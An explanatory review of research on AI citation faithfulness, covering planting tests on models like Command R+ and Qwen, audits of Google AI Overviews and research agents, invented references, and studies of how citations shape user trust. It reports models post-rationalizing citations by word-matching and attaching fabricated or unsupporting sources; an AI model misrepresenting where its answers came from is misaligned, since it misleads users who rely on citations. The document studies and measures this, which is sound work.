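Most citation evaluations check only whether the source supports the claim, so a post-rationalized citation can pass. In the Berlin example, the answer and the citation look the same whether the model took the answer from the page or from its training.

Wallat and colleagues tightened the definition in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), the published version of the paper. The cited document now has to support and affect the underlying claim, not merely the words beside the citation. In one example, a model attaches a citation to the word "tallest" when the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. Many pages contain that word without mentioning penguins.

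Citations that a system adds after writing an answer come too late to shape it. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design. But if the later search happens to return a page the model read while writing, the citation could still meet all three conditions. "Unfaithful by design" is therefore best read as describing the procedure, which does nothing to connect the citation to the page the model used.

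Developers may still have reasons to add citations after writing an answer. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with writing the answer and citations together. They found a trade-off between how much of an answer has citations and how often those citations are correct.

### The planting test

When a model cites as it writes, its citations may not be faithful. Wallat and colleagues propose two requirements for faithful citations. If someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, the model should change its statement or arrive at it another way. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer doesn't change, the citations should stay the same.

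Their experiment tests the requirement about irrelevant material:

1. The model answers a question from retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The experimenters copy a few words from a cited statement and add them to a passage that the model did not cite for that statement.
3. The model answers again with the altered passage in its input.
4. If the statement reappears, the experimenters check whether the model now cites the altered passage for it.

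The experimenters used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere developed and trained to answer from documents. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model named Carl Weathers and cited two passages. The experimenters then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage as well as the original two.

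| Where the words went | Answers tested | Statement reappeared | Model cited the altered passage | Share of reappearing statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passage retrieved for an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| A relevant passage the model had not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

According to the paper's abstract, "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". The 57% is the share of reappearing statements for which the model cited a passage that the experimenters had altered to attract a citation. It does not measure how often citations are unfaithful when nobody has altered the passages.

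The figure also leaves out every case in which the statement did not reappear. Counting those as failed plants would give 273 out of 702, or 39%. Command R+ also cited about three documents per statement on average, so it could add the altered passage without dropping the passages it had cited before.

### Adding a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control without planted words. The control shows how often the model would have cited the passage anyway:

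attributable rate = P(passage cited | words planted) − P(passage cited | no words planted)

The researchers allowed only one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping its original citation. For each test, they planted the four consecutive words from the model's answer that had the most letters.

In one example, Khan and Bhuyan asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the actor's encyclopedia article. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still among its passages.

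The table shows results for passages that the model retrieved but did not cite. The first three datasets use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web pages.

| Dataset | Cited with planted words | Cited without them | Difference, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 14.0 (10.4 to 17.8) |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 0 of 319 | 9.1 (6.2 to 12.0) |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 0 of 433 | 14.8 (11.8 to 18.2) |
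| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 0 of 864 | 2.9 (1.8 to 3.9) |

For Natural Questions, 52 out of 371 is 14.0%, and subtracting the control rate of 0% leaves 14.0 points. Khan and Bhuyan could predict the control rates of 0% in advance. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model always chose its most likely next word, so it would produce its original answer again, which did not cite the passage for that claim.

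The control matters much more when the planted words go into a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. On Natural Questions, the model cited such a passage somewhere in its new answer in 58 of 69 cases, or 84%. Without planted words, the rate was necessarily 100% (69 of 69), because the experimenters had selected passages that the original answer cited. The rate with planted words was therefore 15.9 points lower than the control, so we can't infer anything about post-rationalization from the raw rate of 84%.

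When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the count was 9 of 69 with planted words and 0 of 69 without them, a difference of 13.0 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues also matched citations to statements to get their 55% for similar passages, so this objection doesn't overturn that figure.

It is unclear why Command R+ followed the planted words so much more often than Qwen. The two experiments used different models and prompts, and only Khan and Bhuyan limited the model to one citation per sentence and kept cases in which the planted words did not reappear. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time. The gap between RAGTruth and the Wikipedia datasets is another reason not to treat any of these percentages as a fixed property of a model.

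### Training on correct answers

Some models learn to search the web through reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. A program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained this way, all starting from the same Qwen model. The table gives the attributable rates, in percentage points.

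| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents did detectably better than the original model. R-Search did worse on all four datasets, though the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, where it was 3.0 points. We should roughly expect this, since the rewards don't depend on whether the citation is right.

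But the study could easily have missed a useful improvement, such as a fall from 14% to 10% on Natural Questions. It had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 percentage points, half the original rate on that dataset. The RAGTruth results are more precise, and their 95% intervals include only small improvements, at most 0.5 points for Search-R1 and 0.7 points for ReSearch.

The agents had also learned to run their own searches over several turns, but in the experiment they received five fixed passages and had to answer in a new format. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. Such training could still improve citations when agents choose their own sources.

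### What a moved citation leaves open

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. I would be more cautious, because the planting test changes where the citation points without showing where the answer came from.

In the Heath Ledger example, the model may well have taken its answer from the Ledger article both times. If it then chose a citation by matching words, it would have cited the article the first time and the cartoon the second. The original citation would meet all three conditions for faithfulness, even though a few planted words could change it. Wallat and colleagues' requirement that irrelevant additions not change citations is therefore stricter than their own definition.

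A citation that doesn't change also proves little, because a model that answers from memory might cite the Ledger article every time as the best match. So the true share of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower than 14%. But the test does show that models sometimes choose citations by shallow matching.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered passage could instead be a clumsy attempt to follow instructions, since their prompt told the model to answer only from the passages and the altered passage did contain some of the answer's words after planting. They did not check a sample of cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits. They always planted the words at the end of the passage, so position may also have contributed to the effect.

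### How a model decides to cite

Looking inside a model can show whether it chooses citations separately from answers. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They prompted the model to cite the document only if it had used it.

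They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured how far this changed the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence:

score = (patched run − irrelevant run) / (relevant run − irrelevant run)

A score of 0 means that the copied values made no difference, and 1 means that they fully restored the preference for citing.

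The repeated name was an important signal. When "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, early parts of the network seemed to mark the second occurrence as a match. Copying the internal values at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other could restore or disrupt citing, even though the question was worded identically in both. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that whether the model cites may depend on a process that runs alongside answering and relies heavily on matching names.

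They could also change the citations while leaving most answers intact. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations with a negligible effect on accuracy. Weakening another set removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, with a small loss of accuracy. This fits the idea that answering and citing are partly separate processes, but the experimenters did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how much the two overlap. Most of the work used a single document and one small model.

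*CITECHOICE* (2026) also suggests that superficial features affect what gets cited. In searches by AI agents, adding line breaks and list markers to a passage without changing its words shifted citations by 6.7 percentage points. The formatting might have affected which passages the agents used as well as which they cited, so this isn't direct evidence of unfaithfulness.

Models seem to retain some information about where an answer came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters a one-sentence document and a question. After each model answered, they asked it whether the answer came from the document or its own knowledge. They intervened on the key-value cache, where a model stores internal values for text it has already processed and uses them to generate more text.

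Removing or replacing the document's stored values after the model had answered never changed its reply about the source, but replacing the stored values for the question and answer did. When the replacement values came from a run with the same question and answer but a different document, the reply switched to match that run in every eligible case. The model was evidently using information left over from answering, not simply comparing its answer with the document again.

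That leftover information may only reflect that a supporting document was available. The runs whose replies named the document had a relevant one, and the runs whose replies named the model's knowledge didn't, so the comparison doesn't separate having a source from using it. Afendulev and colleagues also kept only runs where the original answer and reply matched their expectations. Their perfect scores are evidence about what determines the reply, but they don't measure how often such replies are accurate.

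### Changing the source

Abbas and colleagues put false dates and other numbers into retrieved passages, which tests more directly whether a model used a source. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, one model wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, and cited them. Its citations are faithful even though the answer is wrong. When the passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model wrote that the empire began in 1037 but still cited them.

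Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims with a clear result kept the original value even though the passages had been altered, which Abbas and colleagues take as a sign that these claims came from memory. In most cases the models followed the passages, often even when they didn't need them. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the right value without any passages for 220 claims, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of them.

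The rate depends on how believable the false value is. For that Qwen model, it was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. A model that rejects an absurd date may still have read the passage. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that their test partly measures resistance to contradictory evidence. The test also can't show what happens when a passage and the model's memory agree, since both may then contribute to the answer.

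Small editing mistakes can greatly affect the results. In an earlier version of the experiment, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not the titles, where a model could still read the original date. Correcting this cut the Qwen model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Within the Qwen family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, which had 14 billion parameters. The rate might be higher in larger models, but extrapolating that far isn't safe. Stronger models may also detect the false values used in the test. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model reported the false value but also gave the one it had learned in training and flagged the source as apparently wrong.

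### Removing the source

Deleting a passage is simpler than rewriting it but gives a less clear result, because the same evidence may appear in another passage and hide the effect. When Abbas and colleagues used deletion to tell whether a claim came from memory or from a passage, it scored between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*ProvenAI* describes one example in which removing a cited passage had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited passages changed the output more. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the labelling rule normally sets its threshold at the median score, so it classes about half of the passages as influential whatever their absolute effect. The system also used a 3-billion-parameter model, and its full run of 7,405 questions did not include the removal test.

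In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on models that accept text, images, audio and video. They asked each model to cite the parts of the input behind its answer, hid parts of the input, and measured how much less probable the model's original answer became. They then subtracted the effect of hiding the same number of random parts.

In the main comparison, which used a 7-billion-parameter model, hiding the cited parts did more damage than hiding random ones, so the citations gave some information about what the model had used. But they often missed the most influential parts. For documents containing text and images, hiding the cited parts had half the effect of hiding the parts that mattered most when removed one at a time (0.184 against 0.368, in log-probability per token). For audio, it had two-fifths the effect.

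A model's citations can be a fairly good guide to what shaped a particular sentence even when they are a poor guide to what shaped the whole answer. With documents, hiding the part cited for a sentence had 86% of the effect of hiding the part that ranked highest when parts were removed one at a time.

The largest model in that study had 30 billion parameters. Of the citation tests described here, only the original planting test used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and none used a leading commercial chatbot. Limited access to a model need not prevent the planting test, which only requires that the model accept documents from the experimenter and cite them in its answer.

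## How often citations support the claims they are attached to

Readers can open a cited page and check whether it supports the claim, though they can't see whether the model used it. Auditors have checked more than 100,000 claims in AI answers this way, mostly using software. The share of claims supported by their citations ranges from about nine in ten to well under half, depending on the system, the questions and how the auditors judged support.

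### How an audit works

An audit usually has four steps:

1. Choose questions and collect the system's answers.
2. Split each answer into single factual claims.
3. Open the cited pages.
4. Judge whether the pages support each claim.

Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026). For 7,583 of them, Google showed an AI Overview, a summary by its Gemini model that appears above the ordinary results. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 checkable claims, compared each claim with the pages the overview cited, and gave it one of five labels.

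| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim outright | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support the claim only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages contradict each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page addresses the claim | 7.0% |

One overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, while its sources described a flyby. Another listed a company called AXS as selling tickets for the Coachella festival, which none of its sources mentioned. Xu and colleagues count the first two labels as support, so the cited pages supported 89% of claims.

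### Citation recall and precision

Two measures separate claims that lack support from citations that fail to provide it:

citation recall = claims that their citations fully support / all claims

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

Take an invented answer about a bridge, with five claims and six citations, labelled A to F.

| Claim | Citations | What the auditor finds | Full support? | Citations that support the claim |
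|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932 | A | A gives the year | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It is 503 metres long | B, C | B gives the length, C is about another bridge | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| It is the busiest bridge in the country | D | D mentions only heavy traffic | No | 0 of 1 |
| A local firm built it | None | – | No | – |
| It closed for repairs in 2019 | E, F | E reports the closure, F no longer opens | Yes | 1 of 2 |

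Recall is 3/5, or 60%, and precision is 3/6, or 50%. A system can improve one while worsening the other. If the chatbot had given only citation A, precision would be 100% but recall would be 20%. An audit that ignores claims without citations would also make the original answer look better than it is, because its sources fully support three of the four claims with citations.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people apply both measures to early AI search engines. Precision averaged 74.5%, ranging from 63.6% for the worst engine to 89.5% for the best. Recall, the share of statements fully supported by their citations, was 58.7% for Bing Chat and 67.6% for its rival NeevaAI.

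### Three audits of the same product

Two other audits of Google's AI Overviews in 2026 got much lower figures than Xu and colleagues did. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an audit that Oumi, an AI company, carried out for the New York Times using SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions written by OpenAI. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, another OpenAI test.

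| | Trending searches | Factual questions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | March–April 2026 | Early 2026 | September 2026 |
| Overviews checked | 7,491 | 1,609 | 3,474 |
| Text compared with each claim | All pages cited in the overview | The passages that the links pointed to | The pages cited for that statement |
| Judge | A general language model | A specialised claim checker | An earlier version of that checker |
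| Claims with support | 89% | 67% | 47%, or about 57% after correction |

The March and September audits differ in almost everything besides their dates, so comparing them can't show whether Google's citations got worse. Trending searches are often about sport or entertainment, while the health questions averaged 44 words and often described a personal situation. The health subject alone doesn't explain the difference in results, because cited pages supported 94.8% of health claims in the trending searches, although only 74 of those overviews were about health.

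The auditors also checked claims against different amounts of text. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, even if the link beside the claim led somewhere else. Oumi checked only the short passages the links pointed to, so a claim could fail even if its support was elsewhere on the page. But Xu and colleagues did not read social media or video pages. If those pages supported every claim they could have, the share of claims counted as unsupported would fall from 11% to about 5%.

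The health audit's support rate leaves out factual claims with no citation, which made up 20.8% of all statements. Counting them as unsupported would lower the corrected figure from about 57% to about 40%.

Headlines can also make the same data look very different by counting answers instead of claims. In the audit of trending searches, 11% of claims lacked support, but 58% of overviews contained at least one such claim. Accounts of SourceCheckup, a Stanford-led audit of medical answers from 2025 that covered 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, differ on which was counted. Everything PR News' *The Citation Accuracy Crisis* reports that between 50% and 90% of *responses* lacked full support, while Xu and colleagues give the same range for *statements*. Those would be very different results. If each claim in a ten-claim answer has a 95% chance of support, independently of the others, the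 whole answer has only about a 60% chance of being fully supported.

### How well the judges agree

Auditors usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the trending searches, two people labelled 100 claims and reached a kappa of 0.94. The software's label was the same as their final label for 98 of those claims. But they saw only the references that the software had matched to each claim, so this check could miss support that the software had overlooked on another page.

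The health audit's software was less reliable. It agreed with people on 81 of 100 statements (kappa 0.61), and in 16 of the 19 disagreements people found support where the software had not. Agnoli and colleagues used this comparison to correct their estimate from 47.1% to 56.7%, with a 95% interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. The audit scored 12,175 statements, so most of that uncertainty must come from the small hand-checked sample, and checking more overviews with the same software would hardly reduce it.

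In *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), two people sorted 15 scientific citations by the kind of error they contained and agreed with a kappa of 0.763. It is harder to decide whether a claim is too general or only partly supported than to notice a wrong number.

Sometimes the judges don't look at the original source. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), people compare sentences in AI-written research reports with the system's own plan, notes and list of sources. This is a sensible way to find out which part of the system introduced a mistake, but a sentence could pass because it matches a note that misstates the web page.

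### Research agents

Research agents search the web repeatedly and write long reports with many citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models research questions from a pool of 130. Each time a model cited a source for a claim, software checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. The table shows the results for five of the models.

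| Model | Link opened | Page on topic | Page supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's links almost always led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim it was cited for less than half the time.

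The scoring rule may make these figures too low. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software attached it to every earlier sentence that had no citation. Models often cite this way, but some of those sentences may have been the model's own comments or conclusions. The software also scored each citation separately, so if two pages each backed half of a claim, both could fail.

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls, such as web searches, two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. At least 92% of links still opened and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. The scoring rule could also have contributed if longer research produced longer passages with a single citation at the end. Either way, a long list of relevant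 sources doesn't show that a report represents them accurately.

Both companies have released newer models since, and these figures may not apply to them.

### News answers

For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of four assistants gave to news questions in May and June 2025. The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Perplexity and Copilot.

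These rates count answers with no sources at all as having a sourcing problem, so they don't measure how often citations were false. The prompts also asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which most people wouldn't do. Still, some errors were plain. Gemini attributed several remarks to a Radio France programme but linked to a video from the Telegraph, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information.

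The assistants had improved since an earlier round of BBC research. The share of BBC-assessed answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. Earlier in 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and judged all of them bad at citing news.

### How citations fail

The most notorious failure is citing a source that doesn't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York court sanctioned a lawyer who had submitted a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Early chatbots commonly invented references. *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (Aljamaan, 2024) describes a test in which six chatbots were asked for references on ten medical topics. One produced none. The other five produced 500, of which 169 (34%) had made-up titles.

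Search has made invented citations less common, since a system can copy the address of a page it has found. *BizSage* (2026), which introduces a research agent of that name, checked the citations in twenty literature surveys from each of several systems. The agent invented none of its 894 citations, while one competitor invented five and another invented two. The developers were testing their own product against competitors, but there is little room for bias in judging whether a publication exists.

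Models still invent web addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models, most released in 2024 or 2025, and found that between 5% and 18% didn't open. To separate dead pages from invented ones, they looked for copies in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. Between 3% and 13% of all links neither opened nor had an archived copy, which suggests that the pages never existed. Rao and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, but the rates could be too high if some real pages disappeared before anyone archived them.

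Dead and invented links are fairly easy to fix because software can test them. When Rao and colleagues let three newer models check their own links and replace the bad ones, the share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A real source can also be off topic. *BizSage* found that about 40% of the valid citations from one rival agent came from unrelated fields. That agent seems to be an extreme case, because when Onweller and colleagues tested leading models, between 81% and 96% of the citations led to relevant pages.

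The most persistent failure is citing a real, relevant source that doesn't support everything in the claim. If we assume that every page supporting a claim was also on topic, this accounts for about 46% of GPT-5.4's citations in the research-agent audit and 19% of Claude Opus 4.5's. The source may give a different number, report the opposite result or describe a narrower group of people. More often, it lacks a detail that the claim includes. In the audit of trending searches, claims that no cited page addressed were 2.6 times as common as claims that a cited page contradicted.

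These errors are easy to miss because a quick look at the page seems to confirm the answer. Lawyers face the same problem when a case is real and concerns the right area of law but doesn't establish the point. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) therefore tells the people checking legal citations to judge whether the source supports the specific legal proposition, not just whether it covers the same topic.

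### What a citation tells the reader

A citation from a current AI system is a good sign that the link leads to a relevant page. It is a weaker sign that the page supports the claim, especially in a long report or an answer to a complicated health question. Support is also separate from correctness, since a claim can be true even if its citation doesn't support it, and a source can contain the same mistake as the claim it supports.

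In Oumi's audit, 91% of overviews answered the question correctly, but only 39% were correct and had support for every claim. Another 52% gave the right answer but included at least one unsupported claim, often about something outside the question.

AI answers can become correct more often while their sources support them less often. Oumi compared Google's AI overviews from late 2025 with those from early 2026, after Google had changed the model behind them. The share of answers that were correct rose from 89% to 94%, while the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The comparison covered only the 158 questions for which Oumi could retrieve the overview and its sources both times, so it may not represent Google searches in general.

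Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's sources supported it and how accurate it was by physician-written standards (correlation 0.01). Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39.2%. In that sample, citations were no reason to expect a better answer (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

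There are several possible reasons. Gemini may have answered largely from memory, or the system may have looked for citations after writing the answer. Agnoli and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they didn't compare the overviews with answers Gemini gave without searching. Mistakes by the automatic judges would also have pushed the correlation towards zero. And 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost were for omissions, which checking the cited claims can't reveal.

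In one of the health questions, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages. Opening those pages would have shown the parent that the citations didn't support the advice, but not whether the advice was right.

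## What citations do to readers' trust

Citations make people trust AI answers a little more, and bad links may raise trust nearly as much as good ones. Most of the evidence comes from two experiments from March and early April 2024. Both measured how much people said they trusted an answer, but not what they did with it.

### Links chosen at random

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people online and had each of them ask a website ten questions of their choice. The website passed each question to GPT-4, cut the answer to at most three sentences, and displayed it with zero, one or five citations. Each person saw the same number of citations throughout and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

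Each citation was a number in brackets, and people had to hover over it to see the web address. Some people saw addresses from a Google search for pages relevant to the answer, which Ding and colleagues call valid citations. Others saw addresses from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about volcanoes might cite a page about mortgages.

Even the valid citations had no effect on the answers, because GPT-4 finished each answer before the search for sources began. Participants could not see this. They were also randomly assigned to see citations or not, so the presence of a citation was no evidence that an answer was right, yet people trusted the cited answers more.

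| Citations shown | Average trust, out of 10 | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

One citation raised average trust by 0.37 points. Four more added only 0.07, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Ding and colleagues then estimated the effect of having citations separately from the effect of their being random, adjusting for things like age, education and politics. Having citations added 0.394 points, and randomness took away 0.268:

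net effect of random citations = 0.394 − 0.268 = +0.126

On these figures, random citations raised trust by about a third as much as valid ones. The paper's abstract says that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random", but this is hard to defend. Judging by the number and spread of the ratings, the net effect of 0.126 has a standard error of about 0.11, so it is only just over one standard error above zero.

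The true uncertainty is larger still. The analysis treats some 3,000 ratings as independent, although they came from about 300 people, and someone who gives one answer a high mark will tend to give high marks to the others. If ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person, the variance of a group's average grows by this factor:

1 + (10 − 1) × ρ

With a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7 and the standard errors nearly double.

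Random links lowered average trust by 0.268 points, which is also puzzling because they looked the same as valid ones unless people hovered over them. People hovered over citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%. To account for the whole drop, trust in those answers would have had to fall by more than two and a half points. But answers with random citations that people checked scored 7.55, about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers. Ding and colleagues also found no sign that finding a random link made people doubt later answers.

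Part of the penalty may therefore reflect chance differences between the groups. The published figures also don't match perfectly: the two coefficients imply that citations of both kinds together raised trust by about 0.28 points, while the plain averages give about 0.41. Random links may have preserved anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the effect.

When people checked an answer's random citations, they trusted it no more than an answer with no citations (7.55 against 7.73). But people chose what to check, and Ding and colleagues had predicted that those who already doubted an answer would be the ones to look, so the check itself may not have removed the trust that a bad citation adds. Hovering over a citation to see its address can reveal that the page is about the wrong subject, but not whether a relevant page supports the claim.

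### One bad link among several

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 American adults. Everyone read the same answers from Google's AI search summaries to nine queries, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines, but different groups saw different things around the text. People rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a seven-point scale. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged all five ratings to measure trust.

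| What the experimenters added to the AI answer | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| Confidence colouring | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| A general explanation of the system | −0.011 | +0.011 |
| The percentage of users who found such answers helpful | +0.018 | +0.022 |

The main regression gives a standard error of 0.020 for the effect of links on trust, which would make a fluke almost impossible, but it counts each person's ratings as separate evidence, as in the smaller experiment. Li and Aral also ran a stricter test, reshuffling the group assignments 500 times. An effect this large appeared in 3% of the shuffles (p = 0.030), which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.04.

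The stricter test therefore roughly doubles the uncertainty. If the standard errors in Ding and colleagues' regression also need doubling, the effect of having citations still holds, at a little over two standard errors. The penalty for random links is then only about one and a half standard errors, which is well within the range of chance.

Li and Aral also altered some of the links. This changed trust by −0.021, which was not significant, and their abstract concludes that references raise trust "even when those links and citations are incorrect or hallucinated". The experiment was milder than this wording suggests, because the researchers replaced only one link in an answer. The replacement was a broken link for five queries and a link to an irrelevant page for two. They left out the other two queries because Google's own references for them were already faulty.

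A broken link looks like a working one until somebody clicks on it. The result shows that one bad link among several good ones has little effect on trust, probably because few people find it. It doesn't show how people would react to an answer whose links were all bad, or to discovering that a link was bad. The evidence on irrelevant pages is especially weak. The estimated change was −0.009, but the data are compatible with a fall of about 0.14, enough to cancel the whole benefit of having references.

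One of Google's faulty answers, to a question about government policy to fight inflation, included measures for fighting deflation and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References significantly raised trust in this answer, as they did for only two of the other eight queries. A single query can't prove much, but in this case citations made the answer more credible even though one source's title showed the mistake.

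### Colours and general explanations

The confidence colouring worked much like Gemini's old double-check button. Participants learned that green meant Google had found similar content, and orange meant it had found different content or nothing relevant. The researchers assigned the colours by hand, marking claims orange when they found conflicting evidence online. Some answers had both colours and others only orange.

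Colouring lowered trust by more than references raised it. Answers with only orange marks scored 0.338 lower than answers with both colours. If people saw the two versions about equally often, almost all of the overall drop came from the orange-only answers, and people trusted answers with both colours about as much as plain ones. Nobody saw green marks alone, so the experiment can't show what a sign of high confidence does by itself, although Li and Aral say in their abstract that showing the AI's confidence reduces trust whether that confidence is high or low.

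Lower trust may have been reasonable here, since there was evidence against the orange claims. The experiment doesn't show whether people trusted only those claims less or the whole answer.

The general explanation described how Google's AI search works, with its strengths and weaknesses. It had no effect on average, although people who had never used generative AI trusted the answers more after reading it. The text was the same for all nine queries, so it didn't help people tell a good answer from a bad one.

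### Preferring an answer with more citations

In both experiments, people rated answers one at a time. In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), visitors to a public website typed in a question, read answers from two unnamed AI systems with web search, and voted for the one they preferred. The site collected more than 12,000 votes in seven weeks.

To find out what went with winning, Miroyan and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the chance that one competitor beats another:

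P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + β × d))

Here a and b are the general strengths of the two systems, d is the normalised difference in how many sources they cite, and β measures how much that difference matters. For citations, β was 0.209, so when two systems are otherwise equal, a one-unit advantage in d raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

Miroyan and colleagues then had a language model read the pages cited in about 800 conversations and label each page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

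Irrelevant citations counted for nearly as much as supporting ones, which suggests that voters mostly responded to the presence of citations rather than to what the sources said. However, the irrelevant category included loosely related pages and claims that went slightly beyond their source, so many of these links would have looked reasonable even to someone who opened them.

Preferring an answer is also different from believing it. A voter may choose the answer with ten links because it offers more to read or seems to have covered more ground, while thinking both answers equally likely to be true. Voters also favoured longer answers (0.334), which doesn't show that they found them more accurate. Miroyan and colleagues don't treat the winning answer as the correct one, and they describe the analysis as purely correlational. Systems that cite more sources may win because they search more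 widely and write better answers.

### When people look at the sources

Two small studies suggest that people do respond to what sources contain when they can see it. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers, one deliberately better than the other. The better answer drew on relevant documents and covered the topic well, while the worse one came from the model's memory or covered only one aspect. The workers said which answer they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with notes on where each answer came from or what it left out.

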